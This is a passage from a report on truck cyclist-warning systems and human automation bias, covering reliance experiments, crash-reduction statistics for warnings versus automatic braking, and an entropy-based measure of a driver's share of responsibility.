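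Drivers who are tired of a warning can sometimes switch it off, which has the same effect as ignoring every later warning. The rules for the cyclist light let drivers switch off only the collision warning that follows it. But drivers can still ignore the light, and doing so leaves no record that a haulage firm could check.

### When the light stays off

Silence is harder to learn from than warnings. With the strict threshold in the worked example, about 1 in 2,480 turns without a warning involved a conflict. A driver who makes 50 right turns a day would meet one such turn about every ten weeks. In between, almost every time the driver looks in the mirror with the warning light off, there is no conflict to see. If the driver stops looking, nothing bad happens for weeks, and when the light does miss a cyclist, the cyclist may well brake in time. The driver can therefore come to believe that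 looking is pointless long before anything happens to show otherwise.

Silence also means less than drivers may assume, because these systems don't detect everything. Someone who drives a truck with a cyclist warning light during the week and a car with a blind-spot symbol at the weekend could easily expect the car to detect cyclists too, which Kia, for one, does not promise. An engineer would not count an undetected cyclist as a miss if the system was never meant to detect cyclists, but the cyclist is in the same danger as if it had failed.

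It is hard to measure how much less truck drivers look for themselves once they have the warning light. Researchers would have to record drivers' glances for months, and they would rarely see the light fail to warn a driver. The classic evidence that people stop checking comes from simulators, where researchers can plant these failures themselves.

### The first automation-bias experiments

That evidence is more than 25 years old and concerns simple computer prompts, not modern AI. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, the first study to compare people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the study, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, explains the method in detail.

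Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right.

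| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Psychologists call the mistakes in the first row errors of omission and those in the second row errors of commission. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% has no control group, because people without an aid have no instructions to follow, but the gap between 41% and 3% is hard to dismiss. Students who thought the aid was meant to do the monitoring for them missed more.

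The bottom row shows that students with the aid did better overall, because it helped on the 88 events where it worked. They averaged about 0.13 more correct responses on each of those events and about 0.52 fewer on each of the 12 where it failed. At these rates, the aid would stop improving overall performance if it failed on about one event in five, assuming people behaved the same way with a worse aid, which they probably wouldn't.

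Pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine display gave a false fire message. Before the flight, the pilots had been told of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

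Skitka used imagined situations to try to find out whether people in the simulator had checked the other instruments and disbelieved them, or had never checked. In one, 69 students pictured themselves driving home late at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine had no oil pressure while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer did not. This time the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, and they showed no general preference for the computer. They did show some preference for acting over doing nothing, especially when stopping the car was safe. Students showed no general preference for the computer in an aircraft scenario and a nuclear power scenario either. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

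That is probably right for the students, though choosing between two stated percentages on paper is very different from monitoring four displays at once. A later paper, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, uses the same distinction. Weak automation bias is following a system, or its silence, without consulting easily available contrary evidence. Strong automation bias is following it despite knowing about that evidence. A driver who doesn't look in the mirror because the light is off shows the weak kind. One who sees a cyclist in the mirror but turns because the light is off would show the strong kind, though probably few drivers would do that.

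### Wrong advice from AI

Researchers have repeated the basic experiment with AI, or with something they present as AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 243 people sort images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation above each image. The supposed AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, the ones with 60% dark cells. People working alone misclassified these images 4% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw the recommendations.

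More than 80% of the people with the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. The students in the 1999 experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. People in both experiments followed a machine they knew was fallible, but knowing how often a system is wrong doesn't help much in deciding whether it is wrong in a particular case.

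The mistakes also continued after Vicente and Matute switched off the AI's recommendations. People who had used the recommendations without any caution about errors misjudged 24% of the 60% images, while people who had always worked alone misjudged 6%.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, identifies a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly, so even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.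 The review cautions that an AI that errs on 30% of images would be unusually poor, so these figures do not show how often radiologists make mistakes in a hospital.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found much less of this in an experiment that compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 young people of similar education from nine countries. Each person had up to ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the other group did so in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right, so they are not comparable with the 65% from 1999. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong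 advice, which shows that under-use can be the larger problem.

### When is it a bias?

Calling reliance on a machine a bias implies that people give the machine more weight than they should, so we need some idea of how much weight they should give it. Suppose a truck's sensor detects 95% of cyclists, the driver's mirrors reveal 80%, both give equally many false alarms, and the driver has time to check only one. The driver does best by following the sensor every time, and all the driver's mistakes will then be the sensor's mistakes. An experimenter who examined only the moments when the sensor was wrong would find that the driver followed it every time, and might diagnose extreme automation bias even though the driver was making the best possible decisions.

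A fair test therefore has to count successes too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires tests of how well people work with AI to include, in the same measurement, whether they catch its errors and whether they leave its correct output alone.

By that standard, the students in the digit experiment trusted the cues too little. They would have done better to obey the cue and ignore the picture. The better cues had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03 and were right about 92% of the time. With the cue and the picture together, students reached a d′ of 2.39 in the last block, which corresponds to at most 88% correct. The students with the 1999 aid made errors of omission and commission, but they still made fewer mistakes than those without it.

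The cadets' advantage over the public is also less clear than it seems. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the public identified 52% of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. Cadets identified 77%. A person who can barely do the task has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly "undergone extensive testing", and the public had no way of knowing that the researchers had made half the advice wrong. Kahn and colleagues attribute the advantage to the cadets' training with AI, but the cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft could explain it just as well.

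Another standard of comparison is what people would have done without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 consultations with a simulated patient. An AI assistant showed possible diagnoses on the screen in some consultations and ran invisibly in the background in the others. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where they could not. The 17-point difference may be due to the advice or to chance (P = 0.09). Over all consultations, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One of the researchers was from the company that makes the assistant, but the comparison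 with unadvised doctors is a good one, and few studies of automation bias include it.

None of this excuses the radiologists' results or the 35% in the tissue experiment, because in both cases people could do the task well unaided, could see the evidence, and had time to examine it.

For the truck driver, the consequences of each response matter too. Stopping for a false alarm takes a few seconds, so a driver who stops for every warning, knowing that most are false, does not have a worrying bias. Trusting the system's silence is more serious. Suppose that one in 2,480 turns without a warning leads to a conflict with a cyclist (an invented figure), and that a one-second look in the mirrors would reveal half of these cyclists. The driver would then avoid one conflict for about every 83 minutes spent looking in the mirrors. That is well worth the time, so a driver who stops looking is relying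 on the system too much, even if the sensor is far better than the mirrors. The answer would change if looking right meant not seeing a pedestrian on the left, or if the mirrors showed nothing that the sensor could miss.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. In the personnel experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who had read about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, and people who checked more chose better applicants. Vicente and Matute found that wording might matter. In the first of their three experiments, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and a third group nothing. When the advice was wrong, the three groups made mistakes on 13%, 20% and 29% of the images, respectively. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically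 reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

A general caution that AI can be biased and make errors cut the error rate from about 30% to 17% in the second experiment. In the third, the error rate was 32% with the same caution and 35% without it, which is not a reliable difference. The caution seems to have helped more once the AI was off, when people who had read it made errors 15% of the time instead of 24%. So far the effect is too inconsistent for anyone to rely on a written caution.

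Holding people accountable has also had mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, but in their own experiment, reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in airline-type cockpits had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signals that had never appeared, so a driver's account of what the mirrors showed before a crash may be unreliable too.

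Paying people for accuracy may work better than reminding them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with AI advice that was usually wrong. When people could use the AI and weren't paid for accuracy, they almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, got about a third as many right as people without the AI, and felt more confident. When they were paid for accuracy, they asked the AI less often and overrode it more, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people who had no AI. But a driver already has strong reasons not to hit a cyclist, so raising the penalty may change little if the driver doesn't expect the warning light to miss one.

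Training works best when it teaches people about the specific errors they might make. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Those who learned specifically about errors of omission and commission followed 2.6 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Ordering students to verify every instruction did not reliably help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" each time or adding a second crew member. None of these measures reduced errors of omission, which are the main danger with the cyclist light.

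Letting people experience a failure may be more effective than describing one. Kupfer and colleagues summarise experiments on process control in which people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. A haulage firm could do the same in its yard by placing a dummy bicycle where the system does not detect it and asking the driver to turn. But people may then trust the system too little, a risk Vicente and Matute mention for people whose first impression of an AI is bad.

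Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The aircraft experiment used this order, and wrong advice swayed few participants, but participants also rejected much of the correct advice. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so how much the order contributed is unknown.

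Designers can also reduce the effort of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. This is a reason to put the truck's light close to the mirror, so that a driver who glances at one also sees the other.

Graded warnings, such as the truck's early light followed by a stronger signal, are meant to keep frequent false alarms from making drivers distrust the urgent warning. Lees and Lee's simulator results give this some indirect support, because a driver can usually find the cyclist who set off the early light. But they did not test a two-level system, and a driver might also learn to wait for the stronger signal before acting.

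### With a second to act

Most of these remedies assume that people have time to think. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, and the doctors had a whole consultation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias are inconsistent, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

Once the collision warning sounds, the driver should brake. Verifying the warning or deciding independently would use up the time it was meant to provide, and braking unnecessarily at 15 km/h does little harm. By then, the only preparation that can help is earlier practice.

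A truck driver waiting at a red light has time for the other methods. The driver can check the mirrors and form a view before looking at the warning light, just as someone can answer a question before seeing the advice. Training can make this a routine, and a driver who knows what the system fails to detect knows where to look. The routine is harder to follow on the move because the warning light may already be on. If it comes on at the last permitted moment, a driver at 20 km/h has about 0.7 seconds to spare, enough for one quick glance before braking, and a faster driver has less.

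## What warnings prevent on the road, compared with automatic braking

A correct warning can still fail to prevent a crash if the driver is looking elsewhere, brakes too late or has switched the system off. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to react, so comparing cars that only warn with cars that also brake gives a rough idea of how many crashes happen despite a warning. Researchers have made this comparison mainly for crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead. The results apply only indirectly to the truck's cyclist light, which is probably too new for a large crash study.

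### Counting crashes that did not happen

Most of the evidence is American and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for insurers, and PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the road safety agency NHTSA pool their data. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched the equipment records of 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

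Police reports do not show how far each car is driven, and a car with automatic braking might crash less simply because its owner drives less. PARTS therefore also counts crashes in which another driver hits the car from behind. These should happen more often the more a car is in traffic, but the car's own brakes should not affect them.

Among cars with automatic braking, 115,248 had hit the vehicle ahead and 364,432 had been hit from behind, a ratio of 0.32. Among cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 58% lower with automatic braking. After adjusting for driver age, weather, model year and other differences, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49% (95% confidence interval 48 to 50%).

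The adjustments matter even more when the effect is small. For pedestrian braking, the raw counts give a reduction of 26%, but the adjusted figure is 9%. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it would not reveal a mistake in the adjustments.

The method also assumes that automatic braking doesn't make a car more likely to be hit from behind. A car that brakes sharply for no reason may well be hit, and the method would count that crash as a sign of more time in traffic, which would make the system look better. If automatic braking raised the number of crashes in which the car is hit from behind by 5%, the true benefit would be about 46% instead of 49%. NHTSA's *PARTS*, a summary of the partnership's work, reports a check against the mileage of individual vehicles. The check gave a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% from the crash-based method, so the distortion is probably small.

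### Cars that warn and cars that brake

The best direct comparison is in an earlier study from the partnership, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. In it, Aukema, Berman and colleagues used the same method on 2.4 million vehicles that had crashed in 13 states. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, written for the insurers' institute, summarises several studies by the institute's researchers. The table combines these results with those of the 2025 PARTS study. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

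| Equipment | Crashes it should prevent | PARTS estimate | IIHS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-collision warning only | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 16% (13 to 20) | 27% |
| The same warning with automatic braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% (48 to 50) | About 50% |
| Pedestrian warning with automatic braking | Hitting a pedestrian (PARTS also counts cyclists) | 9% (3 to 14) | 27% |
| Lane-departure warning only | Leaving the road, with no other vehicle involved | 2% (−1 to 5) | – |
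| Lane-departure warning with steering correction | Leaving the road, with no other vehicle involved | 5% (3 to 8) | – |
| Blind-spot warning | Hitting another vehicle while changing lanes | – | 14% |

A warning alone prevents about a third to just over half as many rear-end crashes as a warning combined with automatic braking. The PARTS figures imply that, out of 100 crashes that would otherwise happen, drivers with a warning avoid 16 and automatic braking prevents another 33. The IIHS figures imply 27 and 23.

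Cars that only warn are often different models from those that also brake automatically, and their sensors may be worse. The 16% figure also comes from model years 2015 to 2020. PARTS no longer analyses cars with only a forward-collision warning because few newer models lack automatic braking, so nobody knows how much warnings from current sensors would achieve alone. The crash reduction from automatic braking rose from 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in 2021 to 2023.

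The gap between warnings and automatic braking is about as wide for injury crashes. Aukema and colleagues estimated that a warning alone reduced these crashes by 19%, while a warning combined with automatic braking reduced them by 53%. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates the benefit of automatic braking at 55% for moderate or worse injuries.

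The evidence for pedestrians is much weaker. Aukema and colleagues detected no effect of pedestrian braking, and the two estimates in the table, 9% and 27%, are far apart. One possible reason for the gap is that PARTS also counted crashes with cyclists, scooters and wheelchairs, which some cars may not recognise. Every car with pedestrian braking in the PARTS data also had a pedestrian warning, so these figures cannot show what the warning contributed.

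The two organisations seem to disagree about lane-departure warnings. Mueller writes that the warnings have reduced police-reported crashes and cites PARTS among the evidence, but PARTS found a clear reduction only in cars that also corrected the steering.

### Why a warning prevents less

Reaction time accounts for part of the gap. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary one might sound a warning when it is 25 metres away. If the driver takes 1.4 seconds to react, as the truck regulation assumes, the car covers 19 metres before braking starts. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, an assumed value for a dry road, it hits the other car at about 39 km/h. An automatic brake that triggers only 15 metres away and takes 0.3 seconds to work would reduce the impact speed to about 23 km/h.

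Such a crash still counts in most of these statistics, but it does far less harm. In two demonstrations Mueller describes, the institute drove a Mercedes into the back of a stationary Chevrolet, causing about $28,000 in damage at 25 mph and $5,700 at 12 mph.

Many drivers who drift out of their lane are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and some cannot react to a warning at all. This may be the main reason lane warnings achieve so little.

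Other drivers have switched the warning off. In 2023, researchers checked more than 2,000 vehicles at dealerships. Automatic braking was on in 93% of them, but among cars with a lane warning and no steering correction, the warning was on in only 57%. The PARTS data show which equipment a car had when it left the factory, not whether it was on, so the PARTS figures average over cars with the system on and cars with it off. If the lane warning helps only when it is on, an average reduction of 2% would mean a reduction of about 3.5% for the drivers who use it. Even the top of the confidence interval, 5%, would mean only about 9%. Switched-off systems therefore explain some of the weakness of lane warnings, but not most of it.

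Drivers rarely switch off blind-spot warnings. In a similar check in 2016, the warning was on in nearly all the cars that had one. This is encouraging for the truck's cyclist light, because it too is a quiet signal at the edge of the driver's view. The 14% reduction in lane-change crashes is probably the nearest available comparison for the light's effect, though a car changing lanes and a truck turning across a cycle lane are very different situations.

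### Heavy trucks on highways

The main counter-example comes from heavy trucks. Teoh's *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* (2021) compared American trucks that had only a forward-collision warning, automatic braking or neither. Trucks with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 44% less often per mile than trucks with neither, and trucks with automatic braking did so 41% less often. According to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), the data covered 62 haulage companies, more than 2 billion miles and about 2,000 crashes of all kinds, and Teoh compared trucks from the same companies.

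The institute had not expected warnings to do as well as braking. It suggests that truck drivers may differ from car drivers, or that the systems varied between companies. Another possible reason is that the data came from a video-based safety programme. Drivers who know that someone may watch the recording have an extra reason to respond to a warning.

Teoh also examined the crashes that the systems failed to prevent. Among trucks with the warning system, only 31% of rear-end crashes involved a warning, so in most of them the driver had no warning to ignore. When a warning did come, the truck had lost more than half its speed on average before impact, so these drivers were mostly responding, but too late. Among trucks with automatic braking, the system intervened in 43% of rear-end crashes, and about two thirds of those interventions were automatic braking.

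These results show that a warning can work very well for professional drivers, but the data come from highways without junctions, where a driver following another vehicle may have several seconds to react. A driver turning right across a cycle lane may have 15 metres in which to react, so the study gives little reason to expect a 44% reduction from the cyclist light.

### London's lorries and buses

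London has gone further than most cities in changing its heavy vehicles. According to Transport for London figures reported in ETSC's *London’s lorry vision standard saves lives* (2025), collisions with lorries over 12 tonnes killed or seriously injured 51% fewer people who were walking, cycling or motorcycling in 2024 than in the baseline period of 2017 to 2019.

That figure covers the whole scheme, which combines better direct vision from the cab with cameras, sensors and warnings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of warnings. The comparison is also between two periods, with no group of similar lorries outside the scheme, so changes in traffic, cycling or road layout could account for part of the fall.

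*Bus Safety Standard (BSS) Benefits Realisation Analysis* (Smith, Pallikarides and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Transport for London's bus programme by comparing routes that had the new safety equipment with routes that did not, using police injury records from 2016/17 to 2023/24.

| Change in casualties | Equipped routes | Comparison routes |
|---|---|---|
| All casualties, first year to last year | −40.8% | −21.5% |
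| All casualties, first three years to last three years | −29.3% | −24.6% |
| Killed or seriously injured, first year to last year | +47.4% | +78.6% |
| Killed or seriously injured, first three years to last three years | +20.5% | +22.5% |

Total casualties fell more on the equipped routes, which is evidence in favour of the package. But deaths and serious injuries rose on both groups of routes. The increase was 31 percentage points smaller on the equipped routes when comparing single years, but only 2 points smaller when comparing three-year periods. The three-year comparison is more reliable because single years contain few serious injuries.

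The analysis does not show what the warnings contributed. Smith and colleagues separately examined three parts of the package: cameras that replace the mirrors, a system that helps buses keep to the speed limit, and artificial sound for quiet buses. None of these warns the driver of an imminent collision. The standard also covers warning systems for the front and near side of the bus, but the analysis includes them only in the overall result. It also provides little evidence about automatic braking, because braking is among the requirements for 2024 and the injury data end in 2023/24.

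The results also differed across the three parts. Casualties fell by 47.7% on routes with the cameras and 20.9% on the comparison routes. On routes with the speed system, however, the rate of deaths and serious injuries rose significantly more than elsewhere. Helping a driver keep to the speed limit seems unlikely to cause this, so the routes may have differed in other ways. Such differences could also explain the larger fall in casualties on the camera routes.

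Smith and colleagues often could not tell which route a bus was on when it crashed. They recommend using the buses' location records and comparing individual buses in future. Comparing individual buses would be a large improvement, because an equipped route can include buses without the equipment.

### The case for keeping warnings

Automatic braking depends on the same kinds of sensors as a warning, and it too works better for some hazards than for others. In *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes* (2024), Cicchino and Kidd examined more than 160,000 crashes to see how the benefit varies with the type of vehicle ahead. Cars with front crash prevention had 53% fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles, 41% fewer with motorcycles and 38% fewer with larger trucks, according to IIHS's summary of the results, *Better detection of large trucks,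 motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023). Pedestrian systems have also had trouble in the dark, although Mueller notes that newer cars do better.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks for other situations in which automatic braking may be less effective. If cars with automatic braking make up a larger share of crashes on icy roads than of crashes in general, the system may work less well on ice. By this reasoning, automatic braking may need improvement on wintry roads, on curves and for older drivers, as may pedestrian braking for people aged 15 to 19. PARTS stresses that these are associations. Teenagers might, for instance, step into the road more suddenly, leaving any system less time to brake.

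False braking is harder to assess because these studies count only the crashes that braking is meant to prevent. If a car brakes for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, the studies leave that crash out. Teoh's results do cover truck crashes of all kinds, and there trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer crashes, while trucks with only a warning had 22% fewer. Needless braking could explain the difference, but so could other differences between the trucks.

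Automatic braking should require stronger evidence of danger than a warning does, because an unnecessary stop is worse than an unnecessary warning. It will therefore act later and miss more hazards. An earlier warning can alert the driver to some of the hazards that automatic braking would miss or respond to too late. This supports having both systems, but it is a weak argument for having warnings alone.

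American carmakers have made a broader case against strict braking rules. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the rule NHTSA issued in 2024, which requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, to brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians, and to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' association challenged it in court, saying it would frustrate drivers, raise prices and not really improve safety.

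In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking in new cars from 2029 to 2031. The agency's administrator said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). A road safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

The dispute is about how well automatic brakes must work, not whether cars should have them. A few days later, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that 20 manufacturers had kept a voluntary promise to fit automatic brakes to nearly all new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The association's claim about safety is hard to reconcile with a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes. Its doubts are more convincing for pedestrians, where the measured benefit is small, but a small benefit is also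 a reason to demand better systems.

### Vehicles already in use

Braking rules for new vehicles take decades to reach the whole fleet. Mueller gives the example of electronic stability control, which first appeared in American cars in 1995 and will not be in 95% of the vehicles on the road until the 2030s. Owners can add a warning system to an old truck much sooner.

The quality of these add-on systems is often unknown. *Inventory and assessment of commercially available blind spot monitoring systems* (de Winkel, Doumen and Jansen, 2023), written for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reviewed 60 products from 33 manufacturers for trucks, buses and large work machines. The reviewers found reliable detection figures for only one product, which detected about 50% of its targets, so they had to rank the products by price, range, field of view and similar features. One of the highest-ranked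 systems uses a sensor that no other manufacturer uses, and the reviewers did not know how well it works in practice.

De Winkel and colleagues would have preferred systems that intervene, since a system that only warns leaves the responsibility with the driver. They found none that owners could add to an existing vehicle. They presume this is because manufacturers cannot guarantee good performance when another company does the installation. An add-on automatic braking system would also have to work with the truck's own brakes. A warning system may therefore be the only practical option for most trucks now on the road.

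The mining companies' Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table divides protection against vehicle collisions into nine levels. The first six concern the site and the way people work, such as keeping vehicles apart and checking that operators are fit to drive. At level 7, called operator awareness, a system shows the operator what is nearby. At level 8, it advises the operator what to do, for example to slow down. At level 9, it slows or stops the machine itself. The truck's cyclist light would belong to level 7, because it signals that a bicycle is there and leaves the driver to decide how to respond.

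South Africa legally requires level 9 for some machines. Where there is a significant risk of collision, its mining regulations require the machine to warn the operator first, then slow and brake automatically if the operator does nothing. For years the law required only the warning, until the braking requirement for diesel machines took effect in December 2022. De Winkel and colleagues searched the market a month later and found no add-on system that intervenes, but they used a general web search and may have missed specialist mining suppliers.

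Automatic braking is also easier in a mine than on a city street, where no one can ask every cyclist to carry an electronic tag. The mining company decides who may enter and can tag every worker and machine, so the system does not have to recognise a person from a camera image.

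## Measuring how much of the decision was the person's own

A warning can prevent a crash only if the truck driver responds to it, so formally the decision is the driver's. But if a driver brakes whenever the warning light comes on and never otherwise, a wire from the light to the brakes would have the same effect. A second driver, who dismisses some warnings and sometimes brakes with the light off, has the same duty to look before turning, but this driver's own judgement has more effect on what the truck does. The responsibility quantification (ResQu) model of Douer and Meyer expresses how much the driver's judgement contributes as a number between 0 and 1, which describes causal responsibility rather than blame.

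### Uncertainty about what the driver will do

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's information theory. Suppose an observer knows that a driver brakes in a certain share of situations, p, and has to guess what the driver will do in the next one. If X is the driver's action, the observer's uncertainty, in bits, is

H(X) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 for a driver who always brakes or never does, because the driver's choice is predictable. It is highest, at 1 bit, for a driver who brakes half the time, and is 0.76 bits for one who brakes 22% of the time.

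Now suppose the observer can also see the warning light, Y. If the driver usually follows the light, guessing becomes easier. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average. To find it, the observer works out the entropy separately for situations with and without a warning, then averages the two according to how common each is. The driver's share is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

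If knowing the light removes all uncertainty about the action, the share is 0. If it removes none, the share is 1.

Douer and Meyer also give a more general formula for machines that do more than warn. Its numerator is how uncertain an observer would still be about the final action after learning everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. For a simple warning light, the observer would only need to know what the light showed.

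### A driver who mostly follows the light

In this invented case, the light comes on in 20% of situations. The driver brakes in 90% of those and in 5% of the rest.

| | Brakes | Does not brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Light off | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Total | 22% | 78% | 100% |

Without seeing the light, the observer's uncertainty is 0.760 bits. With the light on, braking has a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.469 bits. With the light off, it has a probability of 5%, which leaves 0.286 bits. The weighted average is

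H(X|Y) = 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.323

and the driver's share is 0.323 ÷ 0.760, or about 0.42.

The numerator, H(X|Y), also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the action and the light together. Here that is 1.045 − 0.722 = 0.323. Two other papers, Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) and the cheese-factory study by Douer and colleagues, misprint this expansion as H(X,Y) − H(X). The misprinted version gives the uncertainty about the light once the action is known, and using it here would give a share of 0.37.

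The driver's share is 0.42, even though the driver acted differently from what the light indicated in only 6% of situations, ignoring a warning in 2% and braking without one in 4%. Entropy rises steeply as soon as behaviour becomes slightly unpredictable, so a few such cases produce a large share. The figure therefore does not mean that the driver made 42% of the decisions.

The formula also doesn't distinguish dangerous departures from harmless ones. In this example, 71% of the numerator comes from situations where the light is off and the driver sometimes brakes anyway, which is mostly harmless caution. Ignoring a warning could kill someone, but it contributes less to the driver's score.

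### The share of a rational person

Douer and Meyer combine the formula with signal detection theory to predict the share before anyone has used a system. They assume that the person and the system detect different aspects of the situation, and that the system is designed for the same outcomes the person wants. They also assume that the person knows how good the system is and combines both sources of information in the best possible way. Such a person acts on weaker evidence when the system gives a warning and needs stronger evidence to act when it doesn't. The better the system, the further apart these two thresholds are, and the less often the person's own view changes the action.

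The main example is an automated weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. The operator's share falls below 20% if the system's sensitivity (d′) is more than twice the operator's, and is close to 0% if it is more than three times the operator's. If the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the system, the operator's share is close to 100%.

When the operator and the system are equally good at detection, the operator's share is 60–80% if both are poor, because the system's advice is hardly worth using, and 40–60% if both are good.

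The operator's share can increase when the operator and the system have different priorities. If the system is three times as sensitive as the operator and their thresholds are similar, the operator's share is below 10%. It rises to 40–50% if the thresholds reflect very different views of how bad each kind of mistake is. The operator then has a good reason to overrule even an excellent detector, because its makers set it for someone else's priorities.

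In the model, the operator's share of the decision is the same whether the weapon fires only if the operator approves or fires unless the operator objects, because the operator has the same information and the same choice either way. This result bears directly on rules about keeping a human in the loop, but it leaves out time and effort. A tired operator who does nothing stops the attack if the weapon needs approval and allows it if the weapon fires by default.

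In the cheese factory, the rational operator's share is exactly zero, because an operator who wants to minimise costs should obey every alert. Each tank produces 4.8 true "empty" alerts a day, and a sensor fails about once a month somewhere among the 30 tanks, so Douer and colleagues calculate that 99.975% of alerts are true. Operators estimated that they could correctly remember whether a tank still held milk about 90% of the time, so even when an operator gets an alert but believes the tank is full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Climbing up to check then costs 748 shekels on average, while cleaning the tank without checking costs about 11 in spoiled milk and detergent.

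### Two laboratory experiments

People do not always combine information in the best way, so Douer and Meyer compared three quantities: the share of the decision that a rational person would contribute, the share that people actually contributed, and how much they felt they had contributed.

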